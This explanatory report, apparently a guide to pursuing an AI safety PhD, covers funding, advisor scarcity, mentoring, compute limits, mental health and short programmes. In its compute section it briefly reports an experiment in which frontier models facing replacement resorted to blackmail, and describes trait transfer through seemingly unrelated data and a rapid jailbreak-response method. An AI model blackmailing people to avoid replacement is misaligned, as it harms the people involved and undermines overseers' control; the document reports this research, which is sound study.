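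According to its *PhD programme*, the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI at King's and Imperial focuses on symbolic AI, which represents a system and its behaviour in explicit terms that people can read and software can verify. Large language models don't work this way, so a student who wanted to study deception in them might be a poor fit despite the centre's name. In 2023 a team at King's proposed a new centre called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI, which reached UKRI's shortlist of 32 but was not among the 12 that won funding.

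### Company fellowships

Companies already help shape doctorates at York. NATS, the British air-traffic control company, joined as a partner because it needs approval for its systems and wants research it can use, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*. Other companies pay students directly.

Google has run the best-known scheme since 2009. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million for 148 fellows, who work in 38 countries according to *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* (Rojas, 2026). The number of new fellows may have hardly changed from the year before. Google (2025) reported supporting 255 students with over $10 million, but that figure probably included students from previous classes, because the latest group on Google's list of earlier recipients has only 155 names.

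One of the programme's 11 research areas is "Privacy, Safety, and Security". Google says this area aims to make the internet safer, and invites proposals on topics including encryption, software vulnerabilities and the safety of AI systems. In that earlier group, 16 of the 155 fellows were in this area. Probably not all 16 studied AI safety, and some AI safety students may apply in another area. For example, Elisabeth Kirsten at Ruhr University Bochum, a fellow in the 2026 class, studies how large language models behave in real-world situations, but Google put her in natural language processing.

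Students write their own proposals, of up to three pages, so they choose the topic with their advisors. Google then judges how innovative each proposal is and how relevant to the company's research areas. Students can't apply directly. An American or Canadian university may nominate up to four students, who must have finished their coursework by the time the fellowship starts. The award therefore can't help an American applicant get into a PhD programme or shape the early years of a thesis.

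Google pays each PhD fellow in the United States and Canada $85,000 a year for up to two years. This is more than twice the Future of Life Institute's $40,000 stipend, but Boston University told applicants that $70,000 of it was for tuition and fees, leaving $15,000 for living costs, travel and equipment. That $15,000 is about a third of what Stanford pays its own assistants over an academic year, so a fellow would still need other income. The main financial benefit may go to the advisor or department that would otherwise have paid the tuition. Google pays much less in some other regions, for instance $10,000 for one year in East Asia.

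Google claims no intellectual property from fellows unless they also intern there, in which case its usual intern terms apply. Fellows don't become employees, and Google says the award does not improve their chances of a job. They must stay enrolled full-time and can't hold a comparable award from another company, though government and nonprofit money is allowed. Each fellow has a mentor at Google. In return for its funding, the company gets closer relations with universities and early contact with promising researchers. Some former fellows now lead research at Google.

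Some company awards support only one person. Mace AI, a security company in Miami, is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia's Aikyam Lab in 2026–27, with an option to renew. The student will work on interpretability, safety and related subjects, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. The gift is limited to these areas, so the student and the lab's head, Chirag Agarwal, have to choose a question within them.

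Mace AI tests its customers' AI agents by attacking them as a hacker would. Its co-founder Greg Frank wants to know whether someone could persuade an agent to do things its owner has not permitted, and says a leading university can produce ideas the company could not produce alone. The lab's results could therefore help Mace AI's business even if it has no special rights to them. The university's announcement does not give the size of the gift or any terms on intellectual property. A student considering an award like this should ask about both, and about who will pay if the company does not renew.

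### American grants and student visas

Federal grants to advisors pay many American doctoral students, who choose their topics within the research the advisor proposed. This money became less reliable in January 2025, when a federal funding freeze affected researchers with grants from the National Science Foundation. A professor who doubts that a grant will last has good reason to avoid making a five-year commitment to a student.

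New enrolments in computer science doctorates fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The figure comes from 63 academic units, mostly departments, that reported data every year from 2020. They enrolled 1,446 new students in 2025, but their total number of doctoral students still rose to a record 10,056 because earlier classes had been large. The association expects the fall in enrolments to reduce the number of new PhDs in the early 2030s.

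The fall came despite a rise in applications. Between 2022 and 2025, applications to these departments from abroad rose from 15,469 to 29,071, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. Either departments offered fewer places or more of the people they admitted did not arrive. The Computing Research Association does not separate these causes for doctoral students, but it mentions visa problems as a likely reason for the steeper fall in master's enrolment.

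The American Institute of Physics (AIP) estimated that first-year graduate enrolment in physics fell by 7–9% in 2025 (*Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025*, 2025). Over half of the programmes that had planned to enrol fewer students gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason. AIP had predicted a fall of about 13%, according to APS News (2026). Computer science departments may have made similar cuts, but they have more access to company money, so the physics figures are only a rough guide.

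The evidence on visas covers all subjects. In autumn 2025 the number of new international students at American universities fell by 17%, and the total number of international graduate students by 12%, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. Poets&Quants (2025) reported that 57% of institutions in the same survey had fewer new international students, and that 96% of those cited visa concerns. These figures combine doctoral students with master's students, who are less likely to have funding and may be easier to deter.

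Computer science is especially exposed to changes in visa policy. At least 64% of the new doctoral students in the 2025 Taulbee survey were not US residents. Nonresidents also earned 55% of US doctorates in AI software in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report predicts that fewer nonresidents will graduate in AI because the government has been revoking student visas and discouraging international enrolment.

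None of these surveys counts AI safety students separately, so the number of safety places may have fallen by more or less than 15%. A fellowship could replace a lost grant but could not get a student a visa. Foreign applicants who turned to Britain instead would compete for the limited international places at centres like York's.

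## Why safety advisors are scarce and what students do about it

Funding can help a willing professor take another student, but even a student with a fellowship and a visa needs a professor with room in the lab. The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowship likewise requires a mentor who commits in writing to supporting the applicant's safety research, according to Harvard's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

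### Counting the places

An advisor with six doctoral students at a time, each taking five years, could take on an average of 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 new students a year. Sixty such advisors could take on about 72 a year.

Two directories provide a real count to replace the 60. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* had 64 faculty members in November 2026, which gives about 77 places a year. Professors apply to join, so the directory lists people who chose to associate themselves with the subject, though the institute also invites those who want "free funding" for students or postdocs working on AI existential safety. Before the directory existed, students had to find informal spreadsheets that didn't make clear which problems the professors cared about, according to *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*.

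The other directory, 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, listed 58 people in November 2025. It groups them by research area, such as interpretability or machine-learning security, and gives no criteria for inclusion. Nineteen people are in both directories, so the two together list 103 different people.

| Advisors | Places a year if all six students work on safety | If three of the six do |
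|---|---|---|
| 60 (illustration) | 72 | 36 |
| 64 (Future of Life Institute) | 77 | 38 |
| 103 (both directories) | 124 | 62 |

These estimates are rough because they assume a lab size and a degree length. A lab of six students on four-year British doctorates would have 1.5 places a year. The directories include some people who could not supervise a computer science thesis, such as two of the institute's members, a law professor in San Francisco and a lecturer at a German observatory. But neither directory includes anyone from the University of York, whose centre admits about 12 students a year. They may also leave out security professors whose students happen to write useful theses on backdoors.

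Even the highest estimate is small compared with the number of people entering the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships, mostly short programmes, in 2026. If one in 20 of them wanted a doctorate under a safety advisor, they would need 100 to 125 places, about as many as everyone in both directories could offer.

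Of the 49 institutions in the Future of Life Institute's directory, 41 have only one member, and none has more than four. If an advisor at one of those 41 leaves or turns out to be a bad match, the student may have to change topic or university.

### Why there are so few

Few professors trained in AI safety. Open Philanthropy chose its first AI fellows in 2018. Someone who began a five-year doctorate that autumn would not have finished until 2023, and might then have needed a postdoc before becoming a professor. The Future of Life Institute lists 28 of its 64 members as assistant professors, usually the starting rank for professors in the United States.

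The shortage of senior people extends beyond universities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a field with plenty of young researchers and too few experienced ones to mentor them. It cites John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this shortage pushes organisations to hire people who need little supervision. A professor who can train students is therefore attractive to nonprofits as well as companies.

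AI governance has grown faster than it could train senior people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found over 300 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. Some of the new users of the tag were probably already established academics.

Companies also hire professors away. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. In 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while pay for the top academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Moves from universities to companies sped up after 2017, and young researchers drove the increase.

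Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, and about 70% of those who moved were still at a company five years later, according to 爱范儿's 2026 article *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI has accelerated science and is hollowing out universities"). This is a particular problem for safety because so many of its advisors are early in their careers.

AI companies attract professors with research resources as well as pay. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who appears in both directories, joined Google DeepMind to get the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, 爱范儿 reports. Professors who study the largest models may find it hard to do so outside such a company.

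More professors left in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top American professors leave in droves for AI giants"), which draws on reporting by The Information. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year. He expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, and said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to research with poorly equipped graduate students.

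Companies are also recruiting people who might have become safety advisors. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, went to OpenAI's safety division, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a July 2026 Washington Post article. Google and Anthropic had recently hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs. These moves leave students in mathematics and economics with fewer potential supervisors. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that society could also lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

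*AI Faculty Shortages*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found little evidence that the flow of AI experts to industry had distorted the academic job market, though it used older data and looked at university teaching of AI in general. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. AI as a whole could probably absorb that loss, but AI safety is much smaller. If five of the Future of Life Institute's 64 members left, the field would lose about six places a year, or 8% of the total.

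Some professors take company jobs while keeping their university posts. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that second jobs have provided a growing share of AI academics' income since about 2017. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* associates Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, with OpenAI's safety work.

Part-time company posts can let professors keep training students, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Professors and department chairs at four American universities disagreed about the effect of company offers on academic labs. Some thought the offers were taking away the people who train the next generation, while others saw universities as a thriving part of a booming job market. Part-time posts could support both views. A student might get better equipment and a clearer idea of what companies need. But if the professor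 cut the lab from six students to four to make time, it would have 0.8 places a year instead of 1.2.

Finally, a professor may want to supervise a safety thesis but have grants only for other subjects. The Future of Life Institute opened its PhD fellowship to current students who lacked other money for safety work, which suggests that the problem exists but doesn't show how common it is. 80,000 Hours advises people looking for research experience to apply for safety funding and tell professors if they get it. This advice is harder to follow in late 2026, now that philanthropists have cut back their fellowships.

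### What an outside advisor can't teach

Many students who want to work on safety end up with an advisor from another area. This was already a problem in November 2021, when AI Safety Support brought together four PhD students for *AI Safety Applying to Graduate Studies*. The topics included how to find a supervisor at a university where nobody works on safety, and whether a good advisor matters more than a safety topic.

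Suppose a student in a computer security group wants to build a tool that detects backdoors in AI models. The advisor may know that a similar method failed three years ago, or that reviewers will ask for tests on larger models, which could save the student months of work. But the advisor may have no view on whether the tool would catch a model that was hiding its behaviour, or whether an AI company would ever use it.

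Gleave thinks a doctorate by itself seldom teaches students to evaluate a project's theory of impact, meaning the steps by which its results would make AI safer. Academic rewards don't teach this either, because reviewers can praise a paper that doesn't make any AI system safer. A student could finish with a strong publication record and still be poor at choosing safety problems.

An outside advisor can also leave the student on the wrong topic. 80,000 Hours warns that students easily get tied to a thesis they have little confidence in. One reader of Gleave's post, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and cognitive neuroscience, thought that students usually spent less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. If that is right, someone whose thesis has little to do with safety spends most of five years on work of limited use to the field. The figure is one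 person's impression, and it would be less worrying for a student whose daily experiments are also relevant to safety.

Having an advisor from outside safety is less of a drawback at the start of a PhD. Gleave thinks new students should concentrate on learning to carry out projects, and that other people's ideas and topics outside safety are fine for this. After the first year or two, he wants them to work more on their own ideas. An outside advisor could provide much of what a student needs, but only if they let the student move on from the original topic. Gleave would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

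### Finding safety advice elsewhere

Students can try to make up for gaps in their advisor's knowledge, but most ways of doing this rely on the same small group of experienced people.

With co-supervision, one professor trains the student in a technical field while another advises on safety. The second advisor that ELLIS gives each student could fill the safety role. Safety advisors could help more students this way if co-supervising takes less time than being the main supervisor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. At that minimum, an advisor who spends six hours a week on six students could help twelve. However, the two advisors may want different things from the thesis, and the one who controls the grant will probably prevail.

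An outside mentor needs no formal role at the university. AISIG's Research Hub matches students and early-career researchers with experienced supervisors and can help pay for computing. Short research programmes such as MATS also provide mentors. One reader told Gleave that many researchers would gladly spend 30 minutes a week training newcomers, citing the growing number of MATS mentors. Another replied that these arrangements are temporary, whereas a doctorate provides several years of mentoring, which may be how long it takes to develop good research judgement.

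A doctoral student might have to rearrange other commitments to join LASR Labs, a full-time, in-person programme in London. From 11 January to 9 April 2027, participants will work in teams of three or four, with an experienced supervisor, to write a paper. The thirteen weeks are about a twentieth of a five-year degree, but a student with classes to teach or a grant deadline would need the advisor's permission to go.

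An internship at a nonprofit or on a company's safety team puts students among people who regularly discuss which problems matter, and lets them see whether anyone would use the research. 80,000 Hours cautions that AI safety internships can offer less mentoring than other machine-learning internships and make it harder to publish, so students should ask who will supervise the work and whether the organisation will allow a paper.

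Students who work from a safety research hub get more casual advice, such as a conversation over lunch about why an idea might fail. A student at Berkeley could visit a Bay Area hub every week, but one at Vanderbilt in Tennessee would have to save up questions for an occasional trip.

Reading groups are the easiest to set up. In one format Gleave recommends, a member studies another researcher's agenda in depth, then explains it to the group and defends it in discussion. The agenda's author is not in the room, so people can criticise it without hurting anyone's feelings. In another, members present their own half-formed ideas, which nobody expects to be good yet. He also suggests that the group first make sure it understands a proposal, then fix what it can, and only then criticise the improved version. These discussions teach students to question a project's purpose, but a group of only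 beginners may share the same blind spots.

A student can also get advice on a written proposal from several people. Gleave suggests keeping a list of ideas and expanding the best into one- or two-page proposals. Safety researchers can comment on whether the work would matter, and AI researchers outside safety can say whether it is feasible and technically interesting. This may be the most practical approach for a student whose advisor works outside safety, since a busy safety researcher is more likely to read two pages than to supervise a thesis. Feedback on a proposal will not help much with the daily problems of running experiments, which remain the advisor's job.

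### When the advisor teaches bad habits

A reader of Gleave's post raised the more serious objection that many doctorates teach students to do research badly. The reader argued that students learn to use poor methods, draw conclusions poorly, and write to sound clever instead of explaining things clearly. Some advisors, the reader added, reward fraud or encourage students to fight over who owns an idea. The reader accepted that many PhDs avoid these problems, but thought that anyone who could find only a bad advisor would learn more about research in almost any other job.

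Gleave agreed with much of this. He told applicants to avoid at all costs the labs that put publication above everything else, ignore fraud or irreproducible results, or have a toxic culture. But he rejected the comparison with almost any other job, because even an ordinary advisor's students learn basic experimental habits.

Gleave says a PhD "will absolutely drill into you" the habits of comparing results with baselines, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty, and that these habits are often missing from AI safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring from an experienced researcher. Suppose a student's backdoor detector finds 90 of 100 tampered models. The student should compare it with a baseline, such as a simple existing method. If that method finds 88, the new one has achieved little. The student should also repeat the test with different random seeds, the numbers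 that set the chance elements in training. If the detector finds 90 on one run and 75 on another, the first result was partly luck. The paper should also report a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

He added that students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and reviewers, and that most people he had seen with flawed advisors became fine researchers. He acknowledged that they might have succeeded anyway, since PhD programmes choose promising applicants.

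The two arguments concern different failings. Knowing how to calculate a confidence interval won't stop a student from hiding failed experiments, especially if the advisor expects them to. Gleave's answer is convincing if the advisor is honest but distracted or uninspiring, and much weaker if the advisor rewards dishonesty. Both sides argued only from personal experience.

Gleave also thinks there are enough good, honest advisors for applicants to find one. That may be true across computer science, but it is less certain for applicants who will consider only the 103 people in the two directories, many of whom will have no opening in a given year. These applicants may have to choose between a good advisor outside safety and a poor one within it. The good advisor seems the better choice if they let students choose their own projects, because students can get advice on what matters from other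 people but can't easily replace several years of careful training.

### What to ask an advisor's students

Gleave and 80,000 Hours both recommend talking to an advisor's students before accepting a place. Gleave wants applicants to find out how good the advisor is as a researcher and a mentor, how interested in AI safety, and how flexible about projects. General questions tend to get polite answers, so it helps to ask about particular events:

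- How often did you meet your advisor last month, and for how long? Who helps when the advisor is away?
- Who chose your current project? Has anyone here worked on a topic that the advisor's grants didn't cover?
- When did the advisor last question whether a result mattered, as well as whether reviewers would accept it? Has that ever involved AI safety?
- What happened the last time an experiment failed or someone couldn't reproduce a result?
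- How does the group decide whose name goes first on a paper?
- Could you take three months away for an internship or a short research programme? Has anyone done it?
- Does the advisor work for a company or plan to take leave? If so, who would supervise you?
- Has anyone left without finishing, and would they talk to me?

Current students may be reluctant to criticise an advisor whose reference they need. 80,000 Hours suggests also asking former students, who may have less to lose.

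## What a doctorate teaches, compared with a job or a short programme

People who want to research AI safety can learn from an advisor at a university, a manager at a company or nonprofit, or a mentor in a short research programme. The best choice depends partly on the job they want. A research lead comes up with ideas, chooses which to pursue, and decides how to respond to results. A research contributor, such as a research engineer, mainly carries out other people's ideas. Adam Gleave, who bases this distinction on Rohin Shah's, recommends a doctorate as the default only for people who want to become leads.

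### The case for a doctorate

Gleave thinks AI safety has too few people who can develop a convincing new research agenda. Each additional person could speed up progress, partly by teaching the skill to others. Such researchers must also be competent programmers or mathematicians, because people who only have ideas rarely get far in a technical field. But their ability to judge which ideas deserve months of work sets them apart.

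Researchers develop this judgement by trying ideas and learning which ones fail. On their own, they learn slowly, because a single idea can take six months to test. An experienced mentor can often see much sooner that an idea is unpromising and explain why. A student who brings an advisor one idea a week gets about 26 opinions in those six months.

For example, a student might plan to train a small model to detect when a larger one is lying. The advisor might point out that all the lies in the training data are longer than the true statements, so the detector could learn to measure length. The student can then fix the data that afternoon instead of finding the problem months later.

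Because an advisor can be wrong, Gleave wants students to learn the reasoning behind an opinion and to practise predicting what other professors, postdocs and senior students would think. Eventually a student's judgement will start to differ from the advisor's, which he regards as a sign of progress.

He thinks the alternatives usually offer less of this practice. Companies often set research agendas from above, so junior employees rarely get to explore their own ideas. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. Research assistants at universities mostly work on a professor's ideas, though they often get a publishable project and a strong reference.

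Independent researchers can choose any topic, but they usually work alone and without a mentor. Gleave thinks the lack of a mentor may matter less in some interpretability research, where experiments produce results quickly. It matters more in areas where experiments take months or there is nothing to test.

A doctorate encourages students to develop their own ideas and guarantees at least some supervision. It also teaches them to write for machine-learning researchers outside AI safety, whom the field needs to persuade. For these reasons, Gleave considers a doctorate the best default for future leads.

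Gleave does not recommend a doctorate for most people who want to work in AI safety. Someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer will learn faster on a great engineering team, and a doctorate is of limited use in communications or operations. Even future leads might benefit from a year or two as contributors first, provided the job lets them publish and earn a good reference. Gleave warns them to budget strictly, because moving from a company salary to a student stipend is a massive pay cut.

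The argument assumes that the field needs more research agendas. Gleave accepts that if current approaches are more or less sufficient, implementing and scaling them up may be more valuable, which is largely work for contributors. He also notes that most research leads at companies seem to have PhDs. This is weak evidence that the degree made them good leads, since talented people may be more likely to do a PhD.

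### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* presents the opposing view on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. The author is almost certainly Jan Wehner, because the author's replies to readers appear on Wehner's forum profile. Wehner was a PhD candidate at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to MATS's page *Jan Wehner*.

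Wehner's doctorate was on AI safety, so his criticisms don't come from being stuck on an unrelated topic. ELLIS's *Jan Wehner* gives his topic as representation engineering, which looks for patterns inside a language model that correspond to particular concepts, then uses them to steer the model's behaviour. He is less sure that his criticisms apply outside technical AI safety in Germany.

Wehner first objects that most papers have no effect on the world. A student can spend a year on a paper that addresses an unimportant problem, fails in some other way or never reaches anyone who could use it. Company researchers, by contrast, can put their solutions into practice directly. Wehner makes an exception for fundamental research, which is expected to contribute to later breakthroughs rather than be used immediately.

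Students may also not know which problems matter. Company staff hear about safety issues as they arise, and learn what evidence would convince the people making decisions. Wehner writes that academics often invent a problem, convince themselves it is important and spend years on it. They may first consider whether an idea would make a popular paper. He says other organisations have similar pressures, but in his experience academics generally pay less attention to impact.

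Wehner agrees with Gleave that fast feedback is essential for learning, but thinks doctorates are often bad at providing it. Students may wait months or years to find out whether a paper will get into a conference or whether anyone will use it. They may see their supervisor only once a week, and the supervisor may not know their specific area. People at companies and nonprofits typically have a team to learn from and more contact with their managers. But Wehner thinks the quality of the mentor matters more than the type of organisation.

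He also thinks a doctorate ties people down for too long, especially if they have short timelines, but *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says that starting a PhD does not lock anyone in. Wehner's experience partly supports this. Before starting, he committed to reconsidering the decision later, and he left after noticing that he was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed his work would have an impact. He says that leaving turned out well for him, but that many students who should quit do not, partly because quitting feels like failure.

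Wehner recommends against doing a PhD just because it seems the natural next step, or because a master's thesis went well. A doctorate lasts much longer than a master's thesis and often involves a different supervisor and topic.

He does accept several good reasons:

- Students can try their own ideas, watch some fail and gradually develop research taste, the ability to generate and judge ideas.
- AI safety jobs are hard to get, and a mid- to high-tier PhD programme may be easier to enter.
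- A PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would probably hire another person committed to the field.
- A PhD offers several years of stable employment, which may help people with visa problems.
- Some careers require or reward the degree.

Gleave's argument also relies on the point about research taste. Wehner even says that people would not develop this taste if a boss told them what to work on. The two mainly disagree about how often students get real freedom and good supervision, and whether these outweigh the other drawbacks of a doctorate.

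One reader of Wehner's post argued that anyone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get a place. The reader wrote that a PhD is the easiest source of research funding for someone without the degree, and that students can still attend short programmes. The reader was also advertising a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University and so may not have been neutral, but Wehner welcomed the counterargument.

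### Computing power and access to models

Wehner argues that universities lack the computing power for much important research, and that academics can't see inside the most advanced closed models or use unreleased ones. These limits affect some areas of AI safety much more than others.

An ordinary doctoral student can't train a frontier model. Bhalgat points out in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* that training a single large vision-language model, which handles both images and text, costs more than most academic labs spend on research in a year. A student therefore can't test how a new way of training the largest models from scratch would affect their behaviour. Research on unreleased models requires the cooperation of the companies that own them.

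Researchers can study a great deal after a model has been trained. In 2026, students can download capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave. With suitable hardware, students can examine these models' internal activity or retrain them. They can also pay to send prompts to closed models, which shows them how the models respond but not what happens inside.

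When a reader asked how much compute matters, Wehner called it a "medium-sized deal". He thinks it matters less for interpretability, theory, benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Academic labs can also afford to run existing models, and even do small amounts of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). Bhalgat adds work with experts in fields such as law and medicine.

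| Research | What a student needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Proving what a learning algorithm will do | Time and mathematical advice | Real systems may not fit the assumptions |
| Interpretability | An open-weight model and suitable hardware | Findings may not apply to the largest closed models |
| Red-teaming and benchmarks | Open-weight models or paid access to closed ones | Paid access does not reveal a closed model's internal activity |
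| Small fine-tuning experiments | An open-weight model and a modest computing budget | A method may fail at larger scale |
| New ways to train frontier models from scratch | A frontier AI company's computers and staff | Beyond a university's budget |

University researchers with paid access to the models could have run much of one experiment that Anthropic's research fellows carried out. As Anthropic describes it, the fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or had conflicting goals, some from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

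In another project, the fellows found that one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. A doctoral student could test this with open-weight models.

Working at a company can make it easier to get results used. An earlier fellow developed a way to respond quickly to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. From only a handful of example attacks, the method could block whole classes of similar ones. It became a key part of the safeguards on some of Anthropic's deployed models. A student might have invented the same method, but someone at the company would still have had to notice, test and adopt it. Wehner describes this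 as a general problem for academics, who can show that an idea works on a model with perhaps seven billion parameters but need someone with a larger budget to try it at scale.

Students may also have much less money for computing. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for this, or $60,000 over four months. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2027 doctoral fellows will get $7,000 a year, which must also cover conferences. That would be plenty for a student who proves theorems, but one who runs large open-weight models might have to do fewer experiments or find more money through an advisor.

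*how to do a phd in ai safety* suggests turning such obstacles into research questions. For example, a student who lacks the resources to test a safety method on every answer a model gives could look for a way to select the riskiest answers. Companies might find the result useful too. But this approach won't help if the student's question depends on access to an unreleased model.

Limited budgets can also discourage students from trying ideas. Wehner says he regularly thought of experiments he didn't pursue because he believed he lacked the computing power. Papers don't show this effect, because they report the experiments people ran.

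Students today can do useful research in most areas of AI safety, but they can't study problems that companies have not disclosed. They may learn something about what companies need from internships and outside mentors, though confidentiality could limit how much of it they can use in a thesis.

### How much mentoring beginners get

Gleave says junior company staff rarely get to explore their own ideas, while Wehner says they get more help than doctoral students do. Neither gives figures on how often managers meet junior researchers or what they discuss.

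In a reply to Gleave's post, an OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree described getting direct mentoring from a manager, seeking advice from many other researchers there, and spending substantial time exploring their own research directions. But the employee had taught themselves machine learning and published papers before joining, and warned readers not to generalise from such an unusual case.

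Another reader thought five years as a research engineer would teach research skills at least as well as most PhDs, and would also bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. A third, who knew people at Google and DeepMind, doubted that those companies had the right incentives or structure to train researchers from scratch. Companies and teams may differ so much that none of these views is right about all of them.

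How often students meet their supervisor also varies by university. Most doctoral students in computer science at Oxford do so about once every two weeks, which would mean about 13 meetings in six months, compared with 26 in Gleave's weekly model. This meets his suggested minimum if each meeting lasts an hour, but leaves less time to test new ideas.

According to *how to do a phd in ai safety*, written by a doctoral student, students get very little deliberate instruction on how to do a PhD, and much of it is banal or bureaucratic. It recommends developing a personal research agenda, different from the supervisor's, that explains how the research could reduce existential risk from AI, how it relates to other people's work and how each project fits in. It suggests setting aside at least a day for the first draft and returning to it repeatedly.

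This is close to the skill Gleave wants doctorates to teach. But the author took most of the advice from guides by more experienced researchers, and would have liked to hear it much earlier in the degree. A student whose supervisor never discusses such questions might learn to complete projects without learning to plan a research agenda.

More students may now have colleagues who can help with this. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Safety research is now gaining ground in computer science departments, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called it a very hot topic. Wider interest could make it easier to find labmates who ask whether a result matters for safety, but it won't necessarily give students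 more time with experienced safety advisors, who remain scarce.

What people discuss with a mentor matters as much as how often they meet. An engineer who talked to a manager every day about how to fix an experiment that someone else designed would learn a lot about carrying out research, but less about choosing it. A doctoral student who presents one new idea every two weeks might learn more about choosing ideas, despite having fewer meetings. Someone who wants to become a lead could therefore ask a prospective manager when junior staff last chose a project.

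### Students' mental health

Wehner says doctoral students tend to be unhappy. They work on difficult problems, often alone and with little structure, and may wait months for any encouragement. Reviewers can reject a good paper several times, or another team can publish the same result first. He had poor mental health himself and saw it in others.

Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, although he enjoyed his own PhD. He thinks much of the difficulty comes from open-ended research and would affect anyone learning to be a research lead. His impression is that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may fare just as badly. People in more structured jobs or well-managed organisations often do better.

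The best-known survey, which Teresa Evans and colleagues published in 2018, covered 2,279 graduate students in 26 countries, about 90% of them doctoral students. On standard questionnaires, 41% of respondents scored in the moderate to severe range for anxiety and 39% did for depression, compared with about 6% for each in the general population.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of graduate school. The researchers recruited students through email and social media, and those with mental health problems may have been more willing to answer. Graduate students also differ from the general population in age and in other ways. Because the survey measured each person only once, it can't show whether their problems began before the degree.

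A Swedish study by Sanna Bergvall and colleagues provides better evidence about causes. It used prescription records for all the country's doctoral students, so it did not depend on volunteers. By the fifth year of the PhD, students' use of psychiatric medication had risen by an average of 40% from its level before they started, and it fell after that.

A 40% increase is relative to the earlier rate, so if 5 in 100 students had used medication before, the number would rise to 7. Prescription records also leave out people who never seek treatment. Still, the rise during the degree and the later fall suggest that doctoral study itself harms some students' mental health.

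Neither study looks at AI safety students separately or compares them with junior staff at AI companies. Wehner therefore has good evidence that a PhD can harm mental health, but less that a particular safety job would be better. Independent research may be no easier. One MATS graduate described it as grueling and lonely, and said the connections from the programme had made a huge difference.

Gleave suggests that people unsure how they would cope with a PhD try academic research first, perhaps through a master's thesis or a short job as a research assistant. He advises anyone at high risk of mental health problems to choose an advisor carefully and seriously consider other options.

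### What short programmes teach

MATS supported 446 fellows and worked with more than 100 mentors in its first four years. Fellows in its 12-week summer 2026 programme each had a mentor and a research manager, and worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their mentor's preference.

The main MATS programme lasts twelve weeks, but MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. A fellow who takes a twelve-month extension spends about 15 months in the programme, roughly a quarter of the length of a five-year doctorate.

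MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers. These results are impressive for a programme only a few years old, but they don't show how many of the same people would have succeeded without it.

MATS's 2024 alumni survey had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they have bad intentions. Another 29% were researching alignment independently. MATS combines the two groups when it reports that 78% were doing alignment work.

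The survey may overstate success because alumni chose whether to respond, and those with good safety jobs may have been more willing to do so than those who had left the field. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, and about 56 of the respondents were doing alignment work. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't respond were doing alignment work, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably somewhere in between, but the survey data aren't enough to estimate it more precisely.

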